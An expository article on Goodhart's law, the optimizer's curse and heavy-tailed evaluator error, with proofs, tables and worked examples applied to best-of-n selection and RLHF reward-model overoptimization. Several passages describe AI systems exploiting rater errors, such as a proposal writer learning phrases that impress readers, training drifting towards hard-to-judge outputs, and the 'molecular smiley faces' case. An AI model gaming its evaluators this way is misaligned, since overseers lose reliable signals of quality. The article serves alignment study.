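# Heavy-tailed evaluator error: when choosing the most approved output means choosing the evaluator's mistakes

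## Choosing outputs by a score that contains error

People often choose by having an evaluator score a set of candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Funders choose grants this way, and developers of AI systems do something close to it when they train a language model towards answers that human raters score highly. The scores always contain some error, so searching for the highest score is partly searching for the largest error in a candidate's favour. The harm depends mostly on how often the evaluator makes very large mistakes, and on whether it makes more of them on bad candidates than on good ones. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. If an evaluator's error is heavy-tailed, a hard enough search can return little but the evaluator's biggest mistakes.

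Economists have called the general problem Goodhart's law since the 1970s. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, took it up because human approval is one of their main tools for steering these systems.

### Approval, quality and error

Suppose a research funder asks an AI system for several hundred proposals on a hard scientific question. An expert rates each proposal from 0 to 100, and the funder pays for the highest-rated one. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) studies a similar case, in which people use an untrusted AI system to write alignment research. The post models this as drawing random documents from the space of 10,000-bit strings and keeping those that a human rates highly.

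The rating is the proposal's approval, U. The proposal's true quality, V, is how good it is by the standard the reader means to apply, for instance the value of the results if someone carried the work out. The evaluator error, X, is approval minus true quality, so that

U = V + X

and a positive X means that the reader has overrated the proposal. Four invented proposals show how the quantities fit together.

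| Proposal | True quality (V) | Error (X) | Approval (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | +3 | 65 |
| B | 48 | +24 | 72 |
| C | 70 | −8 | 62 |
| D | 55 | +1 | 56 |

The funder sees only the last column and pays for B, the weakest of the four. C, the best, comes third.

Usually nobody can fill in the middle columns. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) point out that the true score may take too long to compute, be hard to put into words, or be unknown. Their example is that attempts to measure what makes a good scientist end up relying on citation counts. They write the same model with a measure M, a goal G and a discrepancy ξ.

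The equation assumes nothing, since X is defined as the difference between approval and quality. The assumptions concern how X behaves. If a reader overrates every proposal by ten points, the ranking stays the same, so only variation in the error can change which proposal wins. Much of the mathematics also assumes that the error is independent of quality, so that a brilliant proposal and a worthless one are equally likely to be rated 20 points too high. Thomas and Kwa call this a very strong assumption and grant that real cases violate it. They also allow that the split into V and X may be artificial, because the world might contain only pairs of approval and quality, and X might be a subtraction that corresponds to nothing real. For example, among proposals so manipulative that the reader's rating no longer depends on their merits, X can still be calculated, but it is larger the worse the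 proposal is, so it is not independent of quality.

### What it means to select harder

All the selection models start from a base distribution, the distribution of outputs before anyone selects on approval. In the example, it is the range of proposals the AI system writes before anyone has rated anything.

In threshold selection, the funder sets a bar t and picks at random among the proposals with approval of at least t. More selection means a higher bar. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, suggest that this could describe an agent that takes any acceptable action without looking for the best one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the same procedure by the share of candidates that survive, and ask what happens as that share approaches zero. Most of the theorems use this model because it is easy to analyse.

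In best-of-n, the funder draws n proposals and keeps the one with the highest approval. A larger n means more selection. In the example, n is several hundred.

Training changes the system that writes the proposals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a program that predicts human ratings, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly on the reward model. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a trained policy π and a base policy π₀ is the sum, over all outputs x, of π(x) · log(π(x)/π₀(x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on outputs that π₀ almost never produces. Training then aims at the policy with the highest value of

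E[U] − β · KL(π, π₀)

where E[U] is the policy's average approval and β sets the price of drift. More selection means a smaller β. Where an optimum exists (the tail of the score decides that), it multiplies the base probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). With β at 1, one extra unit of approval makes an output about 2.7 times as likely relative to its rivals; with β at 0.1, about 22,000 times.

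KL divergence also puts the three models on one scale. If scores have no ties, picking a random output from the top fraction α gives a divergence of ln(1/α), and best-of-n gives ln n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence is therefore about 4.6 nats for the top 1% and about 3.6 for best-of-100, which is lower because the best of 100 draws falls outside the top 1% more than a third of the time.

Experimenters also measure optimization by KL distance. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) plot results against it for reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which they name as the typical ways to optimize a reward model. A large "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human judgement. Reinforcement learning used more KL than best-of-n, both to raise true quality and later to lower it, but the relation between the measured score and the gold score was similar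 under both methods. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, still measure optimization effort by a KL budget.

That similarity matters because a theorem about threshold selection need not hold for training. Gradient descent favours some solutions over others for reasons unrelated to the score, and it might favour real quality. In the discussion beneath Thomas and Kwa's post, a defender of the simple model replied that developers would have to engineer such a preference, since training on approval supplies only the sum U, not V alone. Until someone does, they argued, the sensible starting guess is that training does about as well as selecting on a high score. The experiment of Gao and colleagues supports that guess, but only for one family of models.

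### Goodhart's law and its variants

Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". For example, suppose a regulator finds that sound banks hold large reserves, and then requires a fixed level of reserves under a fixed definition. The regulator soon learns less from the reserve figures, because accountants arrange balance sheets to meet the definition. Keith Hoskin reworded the idea in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities. Most people now quote her version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

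Neither wording specifies how a measure fails or by how much. A measure that ceases to be good may be slightly less accurate, useless, or inversely related to what it was meant to measure. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished three mechanisms of failure in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*. He later added a fourth, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes all four.

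Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the gap between the measure and the goal. If quality and error are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the proposal with the highest approval will probably have a positive error, so the funder should expect its quality to be lower than its rating. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because every inexact measure produces it.

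Extremal Goodhart arises when approval and quality are related differently among extreme outputs than among ordinary ones. In an example from Garrabrant's 2017 post, approval is a whole number drawn evenly from 0 to 1,000, and quality equals approval except at 1,000, where quality is 0. Approval predicts quality almost perfectly across the whole range, and a funder who draws 20 candidates and keeps the one with the highest approval will nearly always do well. If n is the number of candidates drawn, the winner's expected quality peaks at about 940 when n is near 31, then falls as n grows. By 694 draws, a 1,000 has more likely than not been drawn, and expected quality has fallen to about 500.

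Causal Goodhart occurs only when someone acts on the system as well as choosing from it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses wind-speed data to site windmills and builds so many in one area that they change the wind. It also occurs when teachers train pupils in test-taking, which raises scores on two different tests and makes those scores less informative about other skills. Threshold selection and best-of-n leave the base distribution unchanged, so causal Goodhart does not arise in them.

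Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give an example they call supposed history, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Garrabrant's 2017 example is a programmer who is paid by the line of code and writes a script to generate lines that do nothing. Garrabrant thought this mechanism was the closest to what Goodhart had in mind. The mechanism also resembles Campbell's law, the social-science principle that the more people base decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

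In practice, the variants can occur together. A proposal-writing system that has learned which phrases impress the reader can exploit extreme cases where the ratings are already unreliable, and ordinary noise adds to the effect.

### Overrated, useless, harmful

People cite Goodhart's law for three claims of different strength. The weakest is that the chosen proposal is overrated on average, meaning its expected error is higher than the average error of all the proposals considered. This happens whenever the error varies and is independent of quality. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and the top-rated proposal can still be the best available choice despite it.

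A stronger claim is that as the funder raises the bar, the ratings of the chosen proposals keep rising while their true quality stays flat or falls back towards the average of all proposals. Since U = V + X, the error must then account for all of the further rise in ratings. Independent error can do this, but only if its tail is heavy enough compared with the tail of quality.

Independent error cannot bring the expected quality of the most approved outputs below average, so it cannot support the strongest claim, that the funder would have done better to pick a proposal at random. If the reader's error has the same distribution for every proposal, a better proposal is at least as likely as a worse one to clear any bar, because it can do so with a smaller error. Raising the bar therefore cannot push the average quality of the proposals that clear it below the average of the whole pile, and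 the same argument covers best-of-n. Single cases can still go wrong, as proposal B did. For the expected result to fall below average, the error has to depend on quality, with large overratings falling more often on bad proposals.

The literature uses several names for these outcomes, and uses them inconsistently. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) borrows the terms "weak" and "strong" from El-Mhamdi and Hoang but defines them differently.

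| Name | Used by | What happens as selection increases | Nearest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Among top scores, approval stops correlating with quality, yet expected quality keeps rising to its maximum | Winner overrated |
| Weak | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Correlation among top scores is near zero | Further approval stops helping |
| Weak | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Expected quality stays below some level short of its maximum | Further approval stops helping |
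| Strong | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Correlation among top scores is negative | Further approval lowers quality, though not necessarily below average |
| Strong | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Expected quality falls to its minimum | Worse than average |
| Catastrophic | Kwa and colleagues | Expected quality returns to the base average | Further approval stops helping |

The word "catastrophic" has caused the most confusion. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post objected that ending up no better than with no optimization is hardly a catastrophe, since that is where everyone started, and worried that an AI company might take the theorem as proof that the worst case is harmless. A reply explained that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing one skill entirely while learning another, and added that the base average may itself be bad. If alignment training leaves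 a model no better aligned than before, the developer has failed, and for a very capable system an average draw from the base distribution could be a disaster. Both points seem right, and whether the result is a catastrophe depends heavily on what the base distribution contains.

### Goodhart's Curse

An early AI-specific version of this worry appeared on Arbital, an encyclopaedia-like website, where Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term Goodhart's Curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* defines the term to mean that neutral optimization of a proxy U for some true values V "seeks out upward divergence of U from V". This requires no hostile agent. An AI system that looks for very high values of U will tend to land where U overstates V, and a more powerful system searches more possibilities and so finds smaller flaws. Yudkowsky concluded that powerful optimization is likely to magnify almost any error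 in how people have written down what they want.

Taken literally, that is a claim about harm, and the page acknowledges that its argument does not yet establish it. The exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". The page gives a counterexample, credited to Garrabrant, in which approval and quality are positively correlated and jointly normal. Quality then falls short of approval at the top, but the highest-approved option is still the best choice and probably a very good one. The page contrasts this with a system that people train to produce smiles as a proxy for happiness and that ends up making tiny molecular smiley faces. A world of truly happy people would contain more smiles than usual, but a world of molecular smileys would contain no more happiness. The page offers this asymmetry only as a hint towards the missing conditions. Thomas and Kwa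 later supplied conditions for the case of independent error, where the outcome depends on how the tail of the error compares with the tail of quality.

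## Why the top-rated output is usually overrated

The top-rated output is usually overrated even when the evaluator's error has a light tail. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that for an option of any given value, the errors would average zero over many repeated estimates. Smith and Winkler showed that the chosen option still tends to be worth less than its estimate, an effect they named the optimizer's curse. They suggested that it may be one reason executives distrust the analyses they are given.

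### Unbiased ratings still overstate the winner

In the funder's case, let k be the proposal with the highest approval and m the proposal with the highest true quality. The funder can see which proposal is k but cannot see which one is m. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out in a few lines, shows that the error on k is at least as large as the error on m:

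U_k − V_k ≥ U_k − V_m ≥ U_m − V_m

The first step holds because m is the best proposal, so V_m is at least as large as V_k, and subtracting a larger number leaves a smaller result. The second step holds because k has the highest approval, so U_k is at least as large as U_m. Among the four invented proposals in the previous section, B won with an error of +24, while C, the best, had an error of −8.

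The last part of the proof averages over all the ratings the reader might have given. The true qualities alone determine which proposal is m, and the ratings are unbiased, so the average error on m is zero. The average error on k must therefore be zero or more. As the blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out, it is positive, meaning the winner is overrated on average, unless the funder is certain to pick the best proposal.

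The proof assumes only that the errors are unbiased. They can otherwise have any distribution, be larger for some proposals than for others, and be correlated. Because the proof is this general, it gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

### How large the effect is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment (the average amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds its value) is 0.85 standard deviations. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty, so it keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly.

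Equal options are in a sense the worst case, because the estimates can't help find a better option when none exists. Smith and Winkler therefore also tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ. The disappointment figures they published for this case were wrong. After Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted them, they traced the mistake to their simulation and published new figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

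| Gap between neighbouring options (Δ) | Expected disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected in 2007 | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 98% |

The disappointment still shrinks as the gap between the options grows, but much more slowly than in the original figures. With a gap of one standard deviation, the correct figure is more than double the published one. Anyone using the example should take the numbers from the correction, because the 2006 version is still in circulation. Ben-Haim's notes, for example, reprint it.

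The top-rated option is overestimated less, on average, when the options share the same errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner is overestimated by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overestimate is zero. Estimates for several ways of developing one oil field might behave somewhat like this, since they all depend on the same guess about how much oil is there. A reader's general enthusiasm for a field of research would likewise be a shared error in the ratings of proposals within it.

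### The normal case

How much of a high rating the funder should believe depends on how quality and error vary. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean zero and independent. The funder wants to know E[V | U = t], the average quality of proposals the reader rates at t.

Take a constant b and consider the quantity V − bU. Since U = V + X and the two parts are independent, the covariance of V and U is Var(V), and the variance of U is Var(V) + Var(X). The covariance of V − bU with U is therefore Var(V) − b(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero when

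b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. With this value of b, V − bU is therefore independent of the rating and averages zero at every rating, which gives

E[V | U = t] = t · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The fraction b is the reliability of the score, the share of the variation in approval that comes from variation in quality. If the average quality of the base distribution is c instead of zero, the expected quality is c + b(t − c). Statisticians call this pull towards the average regression to the mean.

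Francis Galton described regression to the mean in the nineteenth century, but it still surprises people, partly because "unbiased" has two meanings. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, plots 2,000 invented cases in which quality and noise are both standard normal. Among cases of a given quality, the measurements average to that quality, but among cases with a given measurement, quality averages only half the measurement. Neyman calls such measurements unbiased in the frequentist sense but not in the Bayesian sense, and a score can also be unbiased in the Bayesian sense alone. Senn (2008) makes the same point about large collections of treatment effects, such as those from a microarray, which measures the activity of many genes at once. Even unbiased studies produce estimates that vary more than the true effects do, so the true effects must on average be closer to the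 mean than the estimates are.

Neyman also describes a case in which the second property holds. A thorough study measures an intervention's short-term effects perfectly but measures nothing about its long-term effects, which are unknown and average zero. The true value is then the measurement plus an unknown amount, so the measurement is the best available forecast of the true value. The funder has no reason to discount it, and the optimizer's curse does not arise. The curse arises when the score is instead the true value plus noise and someone treats it as a forecast.

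Suppose the funder draws 1,000 proposals, and quality and error both have variance 1. Approval then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the winning approval averages about 4.6. By the formula, half of that is quality and half is error, about 2.3 each. A funder who could see true quality would pick a proposal with a quality of about 3.24 on average.

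The winner's approval score is therefore twice its expected quality, but the winner is still the best choice because expected quality always rises with approval. Its expected quality also exceeds the quality of nearly 99% of the base distribution. Adding candidates still helps, although each further unit of approval adds only half a unit of expected quality.

The top-rated proposal will usually not be the best one, however. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) discusses how, even when two quantities are strongly correlated, the case with the highest value of one seldom has the highest value of the other. For example, NBA players average around 6 feet 7 inches, but the tallest player is rarely the best. In the funder's pile, the best proposal has a quality of about 3.24, and since the ratings are unbiased, its expected rating is also 3.24. To get the top rating, it would need an error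 of roughly +1.3, and it usually doesn't get one that large.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse*, writing that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but does not mean the decision is bad. He had reached the problem independently in a 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. Their paper concerns a decision tree in which chance puts the decision maker in one of many situations, each with two options whose payoffs are uncertain. An analyst who picks the option with the higher estimated payoff in every situation, then averages those estimates to value the whole tree, will overestimate its value.

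Averaging normally cancels random error, but it doesn't cancel this one, because the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high in every situation. With two equally good options and independent normal estimates, the average over a thousand situations is still too high by the 0.56 standard deviations in Smith and Winkler's example. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring of two answers to each of a thousand prompts, then reports the mean score of the kept answers, will therefore overstate their quality.

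### When some outputs are harder to judge

So far the error has had the same spread for every proposal. But a reader can check some proposals quickly, such as a short mathematical argument, and can hardly check others, such as a research programme that would take ten years to produce results. Suppose the pile contains equal numbers of each kind, and quality is standard normal in both. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for proposals that are easy to check and 2 for those that are hard to check, and the reader has no bias towards either kind.

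The standard deviation of approval is then about 1.12 for easy proposals and 2.24 for hard ones. A rating of 4 is 3.6 standard deviations above the mean for an easy proposal and 1.8 for a hard one. About 1 easy proposal in 5,800 is rated above 4, against about 1 hard proposal in 27, so hard proposals outnumber easy ones above 4 by about 200 to 1. They are also much worse on average than easy proposals with the same rating. The reliability of the score is 0.8 for easy proposals and 0.2 for hard ones, so at a rating of exactly 4 the expected quality is 3.2 for an easy proposal and 0.8 for a hard one.

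Raw approval therefore favours outputs that are hard to judge, even when hard and easy outputs are equally good on average. In the mixed pile, a higher rating can even indicate a worse proposal. Expected quality falls from about 0.86 at a rating of 2.25 to about 0.80 at a rating of 3.4, because the share of hard proposals at that rating rises from 70% to 94%. The most approved output may no longer be the best choice, although independent error still cannot push the selected average below the base average, which is zero here.

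Training also shifts the mix toward hard proposals, even if the system isn't trying to escape scrutiny. The penalised training described earlier multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which averages e^(s²/2β²) for a normal score with mean zero and variance s². The trained system would write 6.5 hard proposals for every easy one with β at 1, and about 1,800 with β at 0.5.

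A comment on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, uses boxes of gold coins to show how the option with the highest estimate can be a worse choice. Each label gives an estimate of the number of coins and the size of the dice rolled to produce the error. One box has an estimate of 50 with almost no error. Nine others have large errors, and their estimates run from 36 to 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so the box marked 50 is worth more than any of them, including the one marked 60.

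Muehlhauser had in mind a real dispute, in which Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell was sceptical of calculations that gave astronomical expected value to work on reducing existential risk from AI. A commenter pointed out that Karnofsky had to compare moderate, fairly certain estimates with huge, very uncertain ones, and that a correction that treats all estimates as equally uncertain would not help. Another correction does account for differences in uncertainty, but it needs more information.

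### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to treat each score as evidence about quality. The evaluator specifies a prior distribution, which describes how quality varies before anyone has rated anything, and a distribution for the scores given the true qualities. Bayes' rule combines these with the observed scores to give an updated distribution of quality for each option, and the evaluator ranks the options by the means of these distributions, known as posterior means. Smith and Winkler call the method "disciplined skepticism". In the normal case, the posterior mean is the shrunken score, b·t in the formula above. Senn, in another 2008 paper on choosing the best of several treatments, gives it as an average of the prior mean and the measured mean, each weighted by its precision.

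When the funder ranks by posterior means, the expected disappointment is zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof. Let M_i be the expected quality of proposal i given all the ratings, and let the funder choose the proposal with the highest M. The ratings determine which proposal that is, so its expected quality given the ratings is its own M, which is what the funder was told to expect. The funder also does at least as well, on average, as someone who picks by raw rating, because for any set of ratings the M of the top-rated proposal cannot exceed the highest M.

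With a single kind of proposal, the correction leaves the order unchanged because it multiplies every rating's distance from the average by the same b. The funder still learns to expect 2.3 instead of 4.6, which matters for budgeting and for deciding whether to fund anything at all. The order can change when reliability differs between proposals or when one kind has a higher average quality. In the mixed pile, a hard proposal would need a rating of 16 to match an easy one rated 4.

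If a funder has 500 easy proposals and 500 hard ones, the proposal with the highest raw rating is almost always a hard one, rated about 6.8 but with an expected quality of about 1.4. Ranking by posterior mean almost always picks an easy one, with an expected quality of about 2.7. The funder could do nearly as well by discarding all the hard proposals unread, so with these numbers, including them leads someone who ranks by raw rating to a worse choice.

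Smith and Winkler say that the correction requires understanding the uncertainty in both the estimates and the true values. For the funder, this means knowing the mean and spread of quality in the base distribution, the spread of the reader's error for each kind of proposal, and which kind each proposal is. Ben-Haim asks where the Bayesian approach is supposed to get these distributions.

If two readers rate the same proposals and their errors are independent, the correlation between their ratings estimates how reliable the ratings are. But any error the readers share, such as overrating confident prose, counts as quality in this calculation, so the estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler propose a hierarchical prior, in which the evaluator is unsure of the average quality and uses the scores to help estimate it. Each score then shrinks towards a blend of the prior guess and the average of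 all the scores.

If the prior is wrong, the funder can still be disappointed. If the funder in the best-of-1,000 example believed that the variance of quality was 4 when it was really 1, the shrinkage factor would be 0.8 instead of 0.5. The funder would choose the same proposal, but would expect a quality of about 3.7 when it was really about 2.3. A mistake about the reader's reliability is more serious because it can change which proposal is chosen. Suppose the funder with the mixed pile knows that hard proposals are harder to rate, but puts the standard deviation of the error at 1 when it is 2. The best hard proposal, rated 6.8, now gets a corrected score of 3.4, while the best easy one gets 2.7. The funder picks the hard one and gets a quality of about 1.4, the same result as with no correction.

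The funder can measure the overstatement without a prior by having a second reader, whose errors are independent of the first reader's, rate the winner. The new rating is unbiased because the second reader's errors played no part in the choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* compares this to testing a machine-learning model on data not used to select it. In the best-of-1,000 example, the winner's second rating would average 2.3, and the drop from 4.6 would show how much of the first rating was error. This takes only one extra rating, but it doesn't improve the choice. If the second reader instead rated all 1,000 proposals and the funder picked by the average of the two ratings, the winner's expected quality would rise to about 2.6. The funder would then need a third reader to get an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality.

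The shrinkage factors here are constant because the distributions are normal, so a proposal rated 40 would keep the same share of its rating as one rated 4. If the error has a heavier tail than quality, the share of a rating that the evaluator should believe falls towards zero as the rating rises.

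## How the tail of the error decides what extreme selection finds

A reader with normally distributed errors is equally believable at every rating, but real readers are probably less consistent. Someone who usually errs by a few points may occasionally misread a proposal completely, and a rating of 40 is then better evidence of a misreading than of a brilliant proposal. The result of a hard search depends on how common such misreadings are compared with brilliant proposals. To isolate that effect, we assume throughout that quality and error are independent.

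### One big jump or a shared effort

Kwa and colleagues call the error X heavy-tailed if, for every positive c, e^(cx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, where P(X > x) is the probability that the error exceeds x. Power laws and the lognormal are heavy-tailed, as are distributions with tails of the form e^(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1. The normal distribution is not heavy-tailed. The exponential distribution with P(X > x) = e^(−x) isn't either, because the product shrinks for any c below 1.

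The tail of the error distribution determines how much harder it is to find a slightly larger error. With normal error, an error of at least 4 standard deviations has less than a 1% chance of reaching 5. With a power law in which P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−3), an error of at least 4 reaches 5 about half the time, and an error of at least 100 reaches 101 about 97% of the time. A distribution is long-tailed if the probability that an error of at least t reaches t + 1 approaches 1 as t grows. With such a distribution, once a search has found a very large error, finding a slightly larger one takes little more searching.

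The theorems need a slightly stronger property. The error is subexponential if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞

With two draws, the chance that at least one exceeds x on its own is about 2 · P(X > x) for large x. The limit therefore means that when the sum exceeds a large x, it is almost always because one draw is huge while the other is ordinary. Probability theorists call this the principle of a single big jump.

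Suppose P(X > x) = 1/x² for x above 1, and take pairs of independent draws. At least one draw exceeds 100 about once in 5,000 pairs, whereas both exceed 50 only once in 6.25 million. For standard normal draws, two moderately large values are more likely than one very large value. At least one draw exceeds 6 about once in 500 million pairs, but both exceed 3 about once in 550,000. A large sum of two normal draws therefore usually comes from two fairly large draws.

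Approval is the sum of two independent draws, quality and error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* uses this to explain why assuming normal distributions can mislead. If quality and error are both normal, a very high rating most likely combines some extra quality with some extra error. If both are heavy-tailed in the same way, a very high rating comes almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error, with equal probability. If error has a sufficiently heavier tail, nearly every very high rating comes from a large error on an output of ordinary quality.

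### How a high rating reweights quality

An output of quality v gets approval t only if its error is exactly t − v. Writing f for a probability density, the distribution of quality among outputs with approval t is therefore

f(v | U = t) ∝ f_V(v) · f_X(t − v)

A better output needs a smaller error, so its advantage depends on how much commoner the smaller error is. Let s(t) be the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls at t. For values of v that are small compared with t,

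f_X(t − v) ≈ f_X(t) · e^(v·s(t))

The factor f_X(t) is the same for every output, so learning that approval equals t multiplies the weight of each quality v by roughly e^(v·s(t)). If s(t) is large, most outputs rated t are good, but if it is close to zero, their quality is distributed almost as in the base distribution.

For normal error with variance σ², s(t) is t/σ², which grows with t. For exponential error, it is constant. For a power law whose tail falls as x^(−a), it is (a + 1)/t, which falls to zero as t grows. A power-law density is so flat at large errors that an error of 1,000 is almost as likely as one of 997, so three points of extra quality make little difference to which proposals reach a score that high.

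If quality is standard normal, multiplying its density by e^(vs) shifts the whole curve by s, so expected quality at approval t is approximately s(t). In the table below, quality is standard normal and the error has mean zero and variance 3, so the correlation between approval and quality is 0.5 in every row. The Laplace distribution is a two-sided exponential, and Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom is a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails.

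| Error distribution | Rate s(t) | Expected quality at approval 2 | At 5 | At 10 | At 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | t/3 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Laplace | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4t/(t² + 3) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The expected qualities come from the exact formula. In the normal row, the approximation is too high, giving 3.3 at approval 10, because quality shifts far enough to change the rate. Using the rate at the actual error of 7.5 gives the exact value, 2.5.

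Correlation does not distinguish these three readers. At a rating of 2, the reader with Student-t errors is even the best of the three, because most of that reader's variance comes from rare, enormous errors and the everyday errors are smaller than the others'. A test on ordinary proposals would therefore favour the reader who fails under a hard search.

A rating of 20 is far rarer under normal error than under Laplace or Student's t error, so the same rating reflects a different amount of selection for each reader. If the funder instead keeps the top 1 in 5,000 proposals from each reader, the bar is about 7.1 for normal error, 10 for Laplace and 17.7 for Student's t. The average quality above the bar is about 1.9, 0.82 and 0.17, respectively.

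With Student-t error, expected quality peaks at about 1.0, at a rating near 3.4, then falls as ratings rise further. If the funder ranked proposals by posterior mean, as Smith and Winkler propose, it would skip the highest-rated ones and fund one rated around 3.4. This avoids the worst losses from choosing the highest rating, but expected quality still can't exceed about 1.0, however many proposals the funder collects, because the estimate based on one rating from this reader is never higher than that.

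### An older result about outliers

Statisticians reached the same result decades earlier while studying measurements far outside what the prior distribution would suggest. Dawid (1973), in *Posterior expectations for large observations*, studied how the tails of the prior and of the measurement error determine the posterior mean as the measurement goes to infinity. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the prior, the posterior mean returns to the prior mean, so the analysis ignores the measurement. O'Hagan (1979), in *On outlier rejection phenomena in Bayes inference*, distinguished outlier-prone distributions such as Student's t, which lead to this rejection, from outlier-resistant ones such as the normal. Under normal error, an absurd measurement therefore still shifts the conclusion.

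The funder's problem has the same form, with the base distribution as the prior and approval as the measurement. Rejecting outliers is useful to a statistician because it keeps a broken instrument from ruining the analysis. But the funder searched thousands of proposals specifically to find the most extreme measurement, so rejecting that measurement means the search produced nothing.

### Theorems for heavy and light tails

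The statistical result concerns outputs at one exact rating. Kwa and colleagues prove a version for threshold selection with the bar at t. Their Theorem 5 takes independent V and X and assumes that

- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential;
- for some p greater than 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows.

Then E[V | V + X ≥ t] approaches E[V], the base average. This is catastrophic Goodhart.

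The proof compares each quality level's chance of clearing the bar with the chance at quality zero, using the ratio Q(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t). Expected quality above the bar is the average of v with weights Q(v). The proof must show that these weights are close to 1 wherever V usually falls, and that all other values of V contribute nothing in the limit. Kwa and colleagues choose a cutoff h that grows with t, but slowly enough that an error of t − h stays almost as likely as an error of t. The cutoff splits the possible qualities into four regions, which they illustrate with t = 25 and h = 4.

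Outputs with V below −4 are rare in the base distribution and need an error even larger than t to pass the cutoff. Because V has a finite mean, their contribution goes to zero as the cutoff grows.

Nearly all outputs fall between −4 and 4, where the error's tail is too flat for selection to distinguish between them. Q(v) is therefore close to 1, and the base distribution keeps its shape.

When quality v is between 4 and 21, quality and error both have to be moderately large. By the single-big-jump principle, this is much less likely than a large error alone. Its probability remains negligible after multiplying by v, which is less than t here.

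Above 21, quality alone accounts for the jump. Outputs this good could keep the average high even if they were rare, but the third condition makes them too rare to do so.

Theorem 6 covers the opposite case. It assumes that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to 0, so errors above t + 1 become ever rarer relative to errors above t, and that V has a finite mean and no upper bound. Expected quality above the bar then grows without limit as the bar rises, whatever the shape of V's tail. A special case was already known from Gao and colleagues' work on reward models.

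To prove it, pick any quality level c and let p be the base probability that quality exceeds c + 1. Among outputs that clear the bar, compare those below c with those above c + 1. An output below c needs an error greater than t − c, while one above c + 1 needs at most t − c − 1. The ratio of the two groups is therefore at most

P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1) · 1/p

which goes to 0 by assumption. Eventually almost no surviving output has quality below c, and since c was arbitrary, expected quality passes every level. Normal error satisfies the condition. Exponential error does not, because its ratio stays constant, and this is why the Laplace row of the table levels off.

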